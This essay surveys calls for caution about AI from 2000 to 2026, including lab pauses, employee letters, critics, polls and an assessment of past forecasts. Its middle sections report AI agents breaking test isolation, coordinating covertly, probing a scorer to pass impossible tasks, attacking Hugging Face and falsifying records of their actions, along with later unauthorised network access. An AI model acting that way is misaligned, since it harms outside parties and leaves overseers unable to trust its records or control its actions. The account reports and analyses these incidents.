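Governments began discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva in 2014, under the UN convention that restricts certain conventional weapons. They set up a formal group of experts, which first met in 2017. In 2019 they agreed on principles, including that people remain responsible for decisions to use a weapon. The group's recent drafts would prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully and require human judgement and control, suited to the context, over the rest. Many countries want a treaty, but the United States and Russia have argued that existing law is enough.

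Governments have found it easier to agree about nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use them. Their statement included no means of verification, but it addressed the danger that had first concerned CPSR.

The two sides have moved further apart on other weapons. In November 2025 a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 156 to 5 in favor of completing the Geneva group's work with a view to negotiations. The United States, which had supported a similar resolution a year earlier, joined Russia in voting against. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had asked for a binding treaty by 2026, but there was none in early October of that year. The convention's members were due to consider the group's work at a review conference in November. They decide by consensus, so the United States or Russia could block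 a treaty there alone.

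## Calls for caution about advanced AI, 2000 to 2026

While some computer scientists opposed automated weapons, other people worried that companies building AI for ordinary work might make it too capable for anyone to control. Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought this worry to a wide readership in April 2000. By September 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were themselves calling for slower AI development, and OpenAI had twice paused some of its training.

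### Bill Joy's "relinquishment"

In *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay for *Wired*, Joy (2000) grouped intelligent robots with genetic engineering and nanotechnology (building things from individual molecules) because all three might produce things that copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, a self-copying machine can become many. He also thought small groups would be able to misuse these technologies, since they would need knowledge rather than rare materials or large factories.

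Joy expected that by 2030 engineers would be building computers a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, which assumes about 20 doublings, or one every 18 months. He thought this would make an intelligent robot possible, and that robots able to copy themselves would soon follow. The step from faster computers to an intelligent robot is the weak one, because a faster computer still needs a program. Joy wrote that he had never felt he was designing an intelligent machine.

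Joy's second argument, about dependence, came from a passage in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. People would let machines make more and more decisions because the results were better. Eventually the decisions would become too complex for people to make, and turning the machines off "would amount to suicide". Minsky had reportedly said much the same to *Life* in 1970. After reading the passage, Joy found that Kurzweil was quoting Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who had killed three people. Joy considered Kaczynski criminally insane but saw some merit in his reasoning.

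Joy asked for "relinquishment", meaning that people would stop developing the most dangerous technologies and pursuing some kinds of knowledge. Inspectors would check laboratories and companies, and scientists would take an oath like the one doctors take and report colleagues who broke it. He offered biological weapons as a "shining example", because the United States had given them up unconditionally and most countries had then signed a treaty in 1972. The example is a bad one for his purpose because the treaty provided for no inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it and secretly built an enormous biological weapons programme.

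Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, replied to Joy that the developments were inevitable and that ethical guidelines and responsible oversight were the better course. Joy's essay drew wide discussion, but no government gave up research on robots or AI.

### The Asilomar panel

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel on the long-term future of the field. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including Andrew Ng, Barbara Grosz and Oren Etzioni. They met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California. In 1975, during a moratorium on some experiments that combined the genes of different organisms, biologists had met there to decide how to continue the research safely.

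That August, the chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), reported in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that the panel was generally sceptical of an intelligence explosion, which Good had predicted in 1965, and of large-scale loss of control. One group suggested telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were and why scientists felt comfortable. The chairs sharply distinguished their situation from that of the biologists in 1975, who had faced sudden, rapid progress, whereas AI researchers were openly a little disappointed with progress in their own field.

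That was a reasonable ground for calm in 2009, but it would no longer be one if progress sped up. The panel was also more confident than its report justified. Some members wanted research to define "intelligence explosion" better and to work out how likely the different versions were, and without that research it was hard to support the claim that one was unlikely. The panel was more cautious about nearer dangers. It had seen no criminals using AI to make malicious software that learned, but it recommended preparing for them anyway.

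Bart Selman, the other chair, later recalled in a set of slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, that the panel had thought warnings from outside the field too alarmist. Five years after the panel, he says, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently, mainly because machine perception had finally started to work. Horvitz meanwhile turned the panel's one-year study into a much longer one. His *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (2014) traces that project directly to the Asilomar panel.

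### The pause letter and the extinction statement

In March 2023, a week after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, "Pause Giant AI Experiments". The institute had also published the earlier letter on autonomous weapons. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) stresses that the signatories were not asking for a halt to all AI research or to products already on sale.

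More than 30,000 people signed the open letter calling for a pause, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Elon Musk. No laboratory announced a pause in response. Outsiders could not easily have verified one, because OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's size or how much computing it had used. Max Tegmark, who organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) six months later that he had not expected the companies to stop, and blamed a "race to the bottom" between them.

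In *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023), the Future of Life Institute, which organised the letter, also credited it with a stronger draft of the European Union's AI law, hearings in Congress and emergency meetings at the White House. The letter probably helped to get these subjects into the news. But the European Commission had proposed its law in 2021, and ChatGPT had given politicians a reason to pay attention before the letter appeared.

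On 30 May 2023 another non-profit, the Center for AI Safety, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale ...". This time the heads of the leading laboratories signed, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, as did Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most cited researchers in the field.

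The sentence called for no specific action, so a company could sign it without changing its work. It is therefore better evidence of what the signers were willing to call a serious risk than of what they would give up to reduce it. That November, Britain held the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration acknowledging that AI could cause catastrophic harm. Britain also founded an institute to test advanced AI, since renamed the AI Security Institute, which reported one of the incidents of 2026.

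### The superintelligence statement

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute made a stronger demand, for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, AI that would greatly outperform people at essentially all mental work. The prohibition would last until there was broad scientific agreement that superintelligence could be built safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. Hinton, Bengio and Wozniak signed, as did people with otherwise very different views, such as Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump.

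The 2023 pause would have ended on a set date, even if nobody had learned anything by then. The new prohibition would last until scientists agreed and there was enough public support, which fits the worry better, though nobody had said who would judge whether those conditions were met. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* (2025), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who had signed, explained that he did not demand zero risk, only a risk "far lower than it is now". The companies continued their work after the statement.

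According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), on 4 June 2026 Anthropic became the first leading laboratory to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development. It disclosed that its model Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the company's code, and warned that AI might be close to building its successors with little human oversight.

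### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An agent is a model that runs on its own for a long time, using software tools to complete a task. These agents were taking a test of their ability to exploit software flaws. Nolan (2026) reports in the Fortune article *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Hugging Face had detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it with the test.

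OpenAI then let three outside investigators spend six days at the company, two from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and one from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. They found a way to communicate, set up an unauthorised message board, and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of the agents later took part in the attack.

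Many of the agents had impossible tasks, because the test included some flaws that could not be exploited. These agents looked for a general way to get a passing score anyway. They thought they could produce the answers but believed the automatic scorer would check how they had got them. As far as METR could tell, no such check existed. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the scorer worked, whereas press reports had described an attempt to steal the answers.

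Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined in anyway. Agents also researched how to falsify the records of their actions, and succeeded on a small scale in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts that METR evaluated. Developers rely on such records to find out what an agent has done.

The volume of material limited what METR could establish, because its investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI also set the scope and could remove confidential information, though METR did not think OpenAI had removed anything important to the conclusions without disclosing it. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

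The agents' conduct closely matches Wiener's worry about a machine that wins on points. Nobody wanted Hugging Face attacked, but the agents attacked it in pursuit of a score. The attack is much weaker evidence that AI systems want power for themselves, since nothing in METR's main findings suggests that the agents had any plan beyond the test. People at Hugging Face still had to deal with the intrusion, whatever the agents' motives were.

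### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,224 signatures by the next day and, according to Willison (2026), 1,324 a few days later. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and the head of AI safety at Google DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it as companies.

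Mowshowitz reprints the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control them. They said society might need "the option to buy time", but every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing progress, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

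Axios compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma. In an invented example with two companies, each scores 3 if both slow down and 2 if both race. If only one races, it scores 4 and the other scores 1. Each company does better by racing whatever its rival does, so both race and score 2, although both could have scored 3. If an agreement took 2 points from any company that raced, racing alone would score 2 instead of 4, and racing against another racer would score 0 instead of 2. Each company would then do better by slowing down. This works only if somebody can tell who is racing, which is why the signatories wanted tools for that first.

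The comparison also makes the companies look somewhat better than it should, because it assumes that the winner of the race benefits. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who signed, compared an intelligence explosion to a runaway nuclear chain reaction, and nobody would gain by being first to one of those. A company whose leaders fully believed him would have a reason to stop even if its rivals carried on. The companies haven't stopped, which suggests that their leaders think the danger is smaller or expect a less careful rival to get there if they stop.

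The signatories wanted different things. Dean Ball of OpenAI wrote that he did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but that having no plan for one would be negligent. A colleague who signed as "viemccoy" opposed stopping and hoped for many superintelligences living alongside people. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind wanted the option of a slowdown because arranging one would take preparation. Another OpenAI employee pointed out that competition law might be an obstacle, since companies that agree to produce less can look like a cartel.

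Andrew Trask, whom Mowshowitz quotes, compared the first day's signatures with the companies' staff numbers on LinkedIn. About 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's. Most employees hadn't signed, but not signing within a day doesn't mean they disagreed, and senior researchers were much more likely than the average employee to have signed. Axios reports that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, which makes its endorsement less surprising.

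Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought the statement far too mild. It begins by saying that AI could create a much better future but that this isn't guaranteed. He objected that if experts disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it, and its engineers would not start by promising better commutes. He also doubted that security measures could contain a self-improving system. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was soft but thought the vagueness was justified because it allowed people who disagreed about the size of the risk to sign.

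### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI had already paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, the company reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever earned a high score, so the model can also learn to chase scores at this stage. OpenAI used the pause to isolate its research systems better and to extend its monitoring, which had not previously covered every training run or test in which models used tools. It estimated that the new monitoring would add about 20 per cent to the cost of the monitored computing.

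OpenAI was also cautious because its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity ability in the company's own safety rules. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) confirms that it did, meaning that with the right tools the model could find and use unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had restarted its largest training run on 28 August, was still holding back some smaller ones, and planned to release Astra soon with its most advanced cybersecurity abilities restricted.

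OpenAI supported this decision with a test based on the July incident. It gave the models the hardest tasks from the same evaluation and placed tempting targets nearby. The earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, pursued the targets in 56 per cent of tests when it ran without the usual safeguards, and Astra never did. The result is encouraging, but the test covered a kind of misbehaviour that OpenAI already knew about and had trained against.

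The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in a training run got around OpenAI's limits on internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI then paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. ("Inference" means running a model after training.) The Associated Press, in "OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites", instead linked the pause to incidents from the summer. A few days later Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of Astra's successor, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests.

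In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models' abilities outpaced its safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that Anthropic weakened the promise in February 2026 because of what might happen if one developer paused and others did not. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in August, Anthropic argued its most capable models needed no pause as long as it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report.

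Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three cases, after an outside contractor's test mistakenly gave them internet access. Anthropic had halted outside cybersecurity tests and, for several weeks, the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning. According to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*, the company then resumed testing under new rules and moved 150 product engineers to work mainly on security.

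In a letter, the office of Representative Casar, a Texas Democrat, criticised how long this had taken. The first incident dated from April, but Anthropic started to review its records only on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. In one case the model had correctly worked out that its action would be an attack if its surroundings were real, but had then reached the conclusion that they were a simulation. Anthropic later admitted that its checks before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. Any promise to pause when tests show danger, including OpenAI's, will fail to trigger a pause if the tests miss the danger.

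All these pauses were partial and temporary, and each company decided when to end its own. They came about because a company's own agents had attacked somebody, and they still went further than anything a laboratory had done in response to the 2023 letter.

### Amodei's essay and the White House accord

In an essay published on 12 September, "We Must Pace the Frontier", Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to the first proposal without waiting for others. The news agency ANI reported that Altman agreed and promised to do the same, and that Musk, who owns a competing AI company, wrote "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that the industry didn't need a general slowdown.

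The employees had asked the US government for help because companies could not slow down alone. A letter of 4 September, posted on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), instead called for the companies to agree on a pace that outsiders could verify, because its writers expected AI to advance faster than governments could act. Both groups were probably right about the obstacle they described. But the companies would find it hard to enforce an agreement among themselves, and competition law gives them another reason to want a government involved.

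On 29 September, *Forbes* reported, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed what the White House called an accord on "super intelligence". The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding". Its main terms concern how a company checks its own work and don't set a pace for AI development. Trump had said a few days earlier that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". On 4 October, *Gizmodo* reported, he chose Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force".

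### The case against the warnings

Some critics think the danger is far away or imaginary. Ng, who had sat on the Asilomar panel, said in 2015 that he did not worry about evil AI for the same reason he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the methods behind current AI, still argues that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. He may be right, but the incidents of 2026 required only agents that were good at one dangerous skill and persistent in trying to pass a test.

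Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists then at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that the risk from an AI system depends on the power people give it, not on its intelligence. They also argue that businesses and governments take decades to reorganise their work around a new technology. This, they say, leaves time to apply ordinary safety engineering, such as limits on access, monitoring and automatic shutdown. They would rather make society better at withstanding attacks and accidents than restrict who may build AI, because they fear restrictions would concentrate power in a few hands.

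The Hugging Face attack can support either side. Ordinary security worked in the end, since Hugging Face found and contained the intruder, and better isolation at OpenAI might have prevented the attack. On the other hand, nobody had deliberately given those agents power over another company. Hospitals and factories need decades to adopt AI, but that delay also doesn't protect against an accident in a laboratory, where the newest models run first.

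Others suspect the companies' motives. In October 2023 Ng told the *Australian Financial Review* that large technology companies were spreading fear of extinction because they did not want to compete with open-source AI. Safety rules can make it harder for smaller companies to compete. A compliance bill of $50 million a year is half a per cent of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion, but half of revenue for one that earns $100 million. An agreed slowdown could also keep the leading companies ahead. And a company that calls its product dangerously powerful is in a way advertising it, which matters more when the company is preparing to sell shares to the public, as Axios reported OpenAI and Anthropic were.

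The dispute is sharpest over open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In the summer of 2026, another open letter defended them as part of a long tradition of building on earlier work. Willison noticed that Anthropic had not signed. Anthropic replied that it had never advocated a ban but warned that such models could help with cyberattacks and biological attacks. Any agreement on pace would have to deal with open-weight models, because restricting only six companies achieves little if others can publish equally capable models. Extending the limit to everybody would give those six companies much of the protection that Ng complained about.

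These are good reasons to check the companies' claims and read their proposals carefully, but they don't show that the claims are false. Bengio signed the 2023 letter as a university researcher, and Hinton left Google that year so he could speak freely. OpenAI also had little to gain from revealing that its agents had attacked another company.

A third group objects to the choice of subject. Days after the pause letter appeared, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell replied that the letter focused on imagined future minds and ignored harm that companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers and taking people's data. Mitchell is also concerned about autonomy, and later argued against building fully autonomous agents. Their point about attention is fair, but rules that force companies to disclose how they train and test their models would help with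 both present harms and future risks.

Slowing down AI development could do harm even if the warnings are right. According to Axios, roughly 40 per cent of the American stock market depends on expectations about AI, and many officials fear that China would overtake a country that slowed down alone. In 1936 Sir William Bragg made the same objection to the Bishop of Ripon's proposed holiday from scientific research. The objection is strong against a unilateral pause but much weaker against seeking an agreement that includes China. A pause would also harm people who had to wait longer for a medical treatment that AI helped to discover, and campaigners for a pause seldom try to estimate that harm.

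### What the public thinks

In June 2025 the Pew Research Center asked 5,023 American adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Half were more concerned, up from 37 per cent in 2021. Ten per cent were more excited and 38 per cent felt both equally. Because the question was about daily life, the answers do not distinguish worry about cheating in schools from worry about human extinction.

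Pollsters also asked about policy. When Gallup asked 3,128 American adults to choose between two priorities in the spring of 2025, 80 per cent preferred to keep rules for safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9 per cent preferred to develop it as fast as possible with fewer rules. In the Future of Life Institute's own survey of 2,000 American adults, published with its superintelligence statement, 64 per cent thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it.

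The last result comes from an organisation campaigning for that policy, and hardly anyone would choose an option that implied building something unsafe. Gallup's question is fairer because it includes a drawback, but the only one is slower development. People might answer differently if safety meant losing their pension or a lead over China. The polls are good evidence that most Americans would accept some delay for the sake of safety, but not of how much delay they would accept or how many people are afraid.

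These figures are hard to compare with Robert Lee's survey of the early 1960s, so they don't establish that fear has grown. Few of Lee's respondents had ever used a computer, while many of Pew's had talked to a chatbot. Pew's respondents also mostly answer online, where people may be readier to admit to worries than in Lee's face-to-face interviews.

The form of the question matters even more. Lee's respondents could strongly express both of the attitudes he identified, whereas Pew asks people to weigh concern against excitement on a single scale. Someone who is both very excited and very concerned about AI is therefore counted in the same 38 per cent as someone who has barely thought about it.

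## Whether past false alarms count against present warnings

Critics of recent warnings about AI often point to older ones. Wiener forecast mass unemployment in 1950, the Ad Hoc Committee warned of it again in 1964, and a 1970 article in *Life* said that computers might one day keep people as pets. Experts have been raising alarms about thinking machines since the 1940s and none of these disasters has happened, so it seems reasonable to give new alarms little weight.

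### The argument from past false alarms

The newsletter Pessimists Archive, which collects old fears about new technology, uses Wiener to argue that past false alarms count against present warnings. It says the press of 1960 treated him as a better-educated Samuel Butler, and concludes that neither man's prophecies came true, "but this time - like last time - it is different". The argument is old. An essay on automation from the Mises Institute complains that the fear of technological unemployment has kept returning since the Industrial Revolution "despite all manner of refutation".

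The simplest form of the argument is weak. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) lists the claim that AI has existed for 65 years without destroying humanity, so it probably won't. It also repeats the computer scientist Stuart Russell's example of someone who reasons that machines have never killed millions of people and therefore never will. The same reasoning would imply that people alive today will never die, because they haven't died so far.

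The psychologist Steven Pinker makes a better version of this argument in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019) because he explains why the alarms failed. He calls Wiener's *The Human Use of Human Beings* an early example of "tech prophecy", whose dark predictions are "repeatedly refuted by the course of events". In his view, the prophets ignore the laws, habits and institutions that control technology. Governments and engineers learned from accident statistics, for example, and death rates in industry, homes and transport have fallen by more than 95 per cent from their peaks in the early twentieth century. If Pinker is right, the old alarms failed for a reason that still applies, so their failure is evidence about new alarms.

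In *AI safety*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson rejects any argument against AI that would also have been an argument against agriculture or metallurgy. The Bishop of Ripon's proposed ten-year scientific holiday fails this test because it would have closed every physics and chemistry laboratory. Wiener's 1960 argument passes because it concerns machines that pursue a goal faster than their owners can follow, which a plough can't do.

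Pinker's examples of failed prophecy are less convincing than his explanation. Two of them, "1984" and "2001", are the titles of a novel and a film, neither of which was a forecast. He also recalls that in 1976 Joseph Weizenbaum warned his class of graduate students not to work on speech recognition, because government surveillance was its only conceivable use. Governments have used speech recognition for surveillance, as Weizenbaum warned, but it has other uses too. Because a warning can be partly true and partly false, each claim in the record has to be judged separately.

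### Scoring the forecasts

Many old forecasts are too imprecise for anyone to judge whether they were right, as Muehlhauser (2019) found in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* The rest fall into four groups. A forecast is false if its date has passed and the event hasn't happened, or if events have contradicted it. It is early if the event happened after the predicted date, and fulfilled if the event happened as described. It is untested if it says what would happen under conditions that have not yet arisen.

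The most famous forecasts with deadlines came from optimists. On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon gave an after-dinner speech in Pittsburgh, which Simon and Newell (1958) published as *Heuristic Problem Solving*. He said the world now had "machines that think, that learn, and that create". He made four forecasts for the next ten years, which Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints: a computer would become world chess champion, a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem, a computer would write music that critics thought had considerable aesthetic value, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of statements about them. Simon admitted that successful examples were "still very few". One was a program he, Newell and J. C. Shaw had written to find proofs.

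IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, thirty years later than forecast. In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s, though people had come up with the conjecture itself. Psychologists never made computer programs the usual form for their theories. The forecast about music is hard to judge because Simon did not say which critics the music had to impress.

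In 1960 Wiener reported that some of his friends expected machines to play master-level chess in 10 to 25 years. He declined to guess himself because he was no expert on chess. A note on the Fermat's Library copy of his paper puts the actual wait at about 23 years, within the range his friends gave.

| Forecast | Due | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiener, 1949–50: unemployment worse than in the 1930s | 1959–69 | US unemployment never averaged more than 6.7 per cent in a year | False |
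| Simon and Newell, 1957: a computer is chess champion | 1967 | Deep Blue won in 1997 | Early |
| Simon and Newell, 1957: a computer discovers and proves an important theorem | 1967 | A program proved a known conjecture in 1996 | Early |
| Simon and Newell, 1957: most psychological theories are programs | 1967 | Most are not | False |
| Wiener's friends, 1960: master-level chess | 1970–85 | About 1983 | Fulfilled |
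| Wiener, 1960: a learning machine chases points against its owners' wishes | No date | AI agents attacked a company to pass a test in 2026 | Fulfilled on a small scale |
| Wiener, 1960: such a machine sacrifices a country in a nuclear war | No date | No government is known to have given one control | Untested |
| Good, 1962: machines that design better machines cause an explosion in science | 1978 | No such explosion by then or since | False |
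| Burck, 1964: computers turn out popular tunes more cheaply than songwriters | About 1984 | Roughly 60 years instead of 20 | Early |
| Samuel, 1964: people always understand more than the machines they teach | No date | A program taught itself chess far beyond its makers' level in 2017 | False, at least for games |

The score for Burck's tunes follows Kahn (2024), who judges in *Researchers in 1964 were already warning about the risks of AI* that the forecast was off by at least a factor of three. The program in the last row is DeepMind's AlphaZero, which started with only the rules of chess and learned by playing against itself. Samuel's claim depended on people having to show a machine how to do each thing, but nobody showed AlphaZero how to play well.

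Ten forecasts are too few to give a reliable rate, and a different selection would give a different rate. Still, most of the missed dates in the table belong to people who were looking forward to the machines. Muehlhauser (2016) found more such forecasts. In 1959 Good guessed that a useful artificial brain would take about 20 years, and by 1970 he had moved his date for an ultraintelligent machine to 1994, give or take ten years. Simon forecast in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser shows that Simon still expected people to keep the work in which they had the greatest relative advantage, such as dealing with other people face to face, so the forecast was not the warning about jobs that it sounds like.

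Sceptics can still argue from the optimists' mistakes. If experts keep expecting capable machines too soon, people who fear those machines will tend to warn too early as well. But experts disagreed. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, which Muehlhauser also reports, 27 per cent expected adult human-level intelligence within 20 years and 42 per cent thought it would take more than 50. The larger group was right, since machines had not reached that level by 1992 or, on most definitions, by 2022.

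More recent experts have predicted some advances too late and others too early. According to a table in Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, they expected AI to write simple sorting programs in 2026, but it did so in 2021. They also expected a robot to fold laundry as well as the best humans by about 2021, but this had not happened when the table appeared.

Wiener's forecast of unemployment is the sceptics' strongest example. In a passage that Rough Type reprints, he wrote that "it is perfectly clear" that automatic machines would cause worse unemployment than the depression. Samuel (1981) explained part of the mistake. In the early 1950s most people, including Wiener, underestimated how hard it would be to connect a computer to the real world, and hardly anyone realised how much even the most menial factory job depends on sight, so the machines Wiener had in mind did not arrive on time.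 His forecast was false for the period he gave, but the economic argument behind it is largely untested, because it concerned machines that could do any ordinary person's job for less than a living wage.

### Warnings about machines that did not exist yet

Several of the old warnings concerned machines that nobody had built, so the absence of a disaster is little evidence against them. Astral Codex Ten's *Against the generalized anti caution* defends such warnings with the example of a doctor whose patient wants to try a new drug. The doctor warns that 100 mg might be unsafe, then says the same about 250 mg and 500 mg, but the patient takes each dose and is fine. The patient decides that the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies. The doctor had said only that nobody had checked whether the smaller doses were safe, not that they would kill anyone.

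How much credit a warner should lose depends on how confident the warning was. If you start out thinking it equally likely that each new step carries a 2 per cent chance of disaster or no chance at all, three safe steps lower the probability of the more worrying theory only from 50 to 48.5 per cent, because three safe steps were 94 per cent likely even under that theory. If the warner had claimed a 90 per cent chance at each step, the same three steps would lower the probability from 50 to 0.1 per cent. By this standard, Wiener should lose a lot of credit for "perfectly clear", unlike the doctor, who should lose almost none.

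One objection is that "not yet" can excuse any failed warning. The post responds with an invented character, Penny Panic, who warns before each election that the Republicans will abolish elections if they win. They win, elections continue, and she repeats the warning. The risk of dictatorship doesn't grow from one election to the next, so each failed warning counts against her. The post argues that AI is more like the drug, because its danger grows with its power, as the drug's grows with the dose, and AI must become powerful eventually.

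Every drug is poisonous at some dose, and AI will probably be *able* to do enormous harm at some point, but it doesn't follow that AI will eventually do that harm or escape from control. The drug example gives good reason to test each new system before using it, as the post recommends, but little reason to expect a disaster.

A warner who says "not yet" can be proved wrong if they specify what a machine would have to be able to do and what would happen then. Suppose someone warns that AI agents able to work alone for a month will escape their owners' control. If thousands of such agents work for ten years with access to important systems and none escapes, the warning was wrong. A warner who then changes "a month" to "a year" without a reason is behaving like Penny Panic. Few of the older warnings were this specific, which made them hard to refute but also less useful.

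### Harms that people prevented

Another reply is that people prevented some disasters by heeding the warnings. The introduction to Pinker's essay lists the Y2K bug among imagined disasters. Many programs stored years as two digits, so they might have read 2000 as 1900. Programmers spent years correcting them, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. It would be strange to count the warnings entirely as a false alarm. But some countries that did much less work also had few problems, so the danger was probably smaller than the most worried people claimed.

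This reply is easy to abuse, since anyone whose predicted disaster doesn't happen can claim to have prevented it. It is convincing only when someone can identify what people did and show how it would have stopped the harm. The fences and interlocks around factory robots meet this standard, because a robot can't crush someone who is kept away from it. Wiener's forecast of mass unemployment does not, because nobody reorganised society around values other than buying and selling, as he had asked, and mass unemployment still didn't come.

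Pinker's statistics on accidents can be read the same way. He uses them to show that alarm is unnecessary, but machinery became safer partly because people complained about deaths and demanded rules. His explanation also depends on engineers learning from accidents, which requires that people survive to study them. That works well for robots and cars, but it would work badly for the nuclear war that Wiener described, or for any failure that could happen only once.

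### Whether this time is different

A reader commenting below the Pessimists Archive post gives the most common reply, that Wiener and others underestimated how hard it was to build human-level AI and that people are close to it now. But people who gave earlier warnings also said that their machines were different from previous ones. Wiener argued in 1960 that Butler's machines had only power, whereas those of his own day had some capacity for thought and communication. Mattick (1962) described a widespread fear that the changes in automation amounted to "a difference in kind". According to The New York Review of Books, the Ad Hoc Committee called automation a radical break with earlier machinery.

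The claim that capability has changed therefore needs evidence, and there is now much better evidence than Wiener had. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person, and tracks the length of task that an AI model can complete half the time. That length rose from about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, to at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, an increase of more than 250 times. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. A model that fails half the time is also too unreliable to run a factory, and the tasks are mostly about software.

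The old alarms failed partly because the machines could do so little, and these results remove that reason. In 2019 Pinker could fairly describe AI systems as idiot savants, nearly useless outside the problem each was built for, but that description no longer fits. The results don't show that the new abilities are dangerous, and they don't affect his argument that institutions will adapt.

The break-in at Hugging Face affects some of what Pinker wrote. He thought it absurd that people clever enough to build a very powerful AI would give it control without testing it, or that such an AI would cause havoc by misunderstanding its instructions. The attack happened during a test, and some of the agents knew the attack was outside their task, so misunderstanding was not the main problem. But people contained the attack and then changed their procedures, much as Pinker would have expected.

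Some sceptics have changed their minds, including the journalist Dylan Matthews, who left a 2015 conference convinced that worries about AI were a distraction from global poverty. In *The AI people have been right a lot* (2026), he writes that he was obviously wrong to dismiss them. He notes that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecast in 2024 that companies would invest $520 billion in AI infrastructure in 2026, and that the real figure was on track for $650 billion or more. Matthews now works for an organisation that funds AI safety research, and he chose which forecasters to mention. His examples are good evidence that some worried people foresaw how fast AI would improve, but not that the harms they fear will follow.

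### What a new alarm is worth

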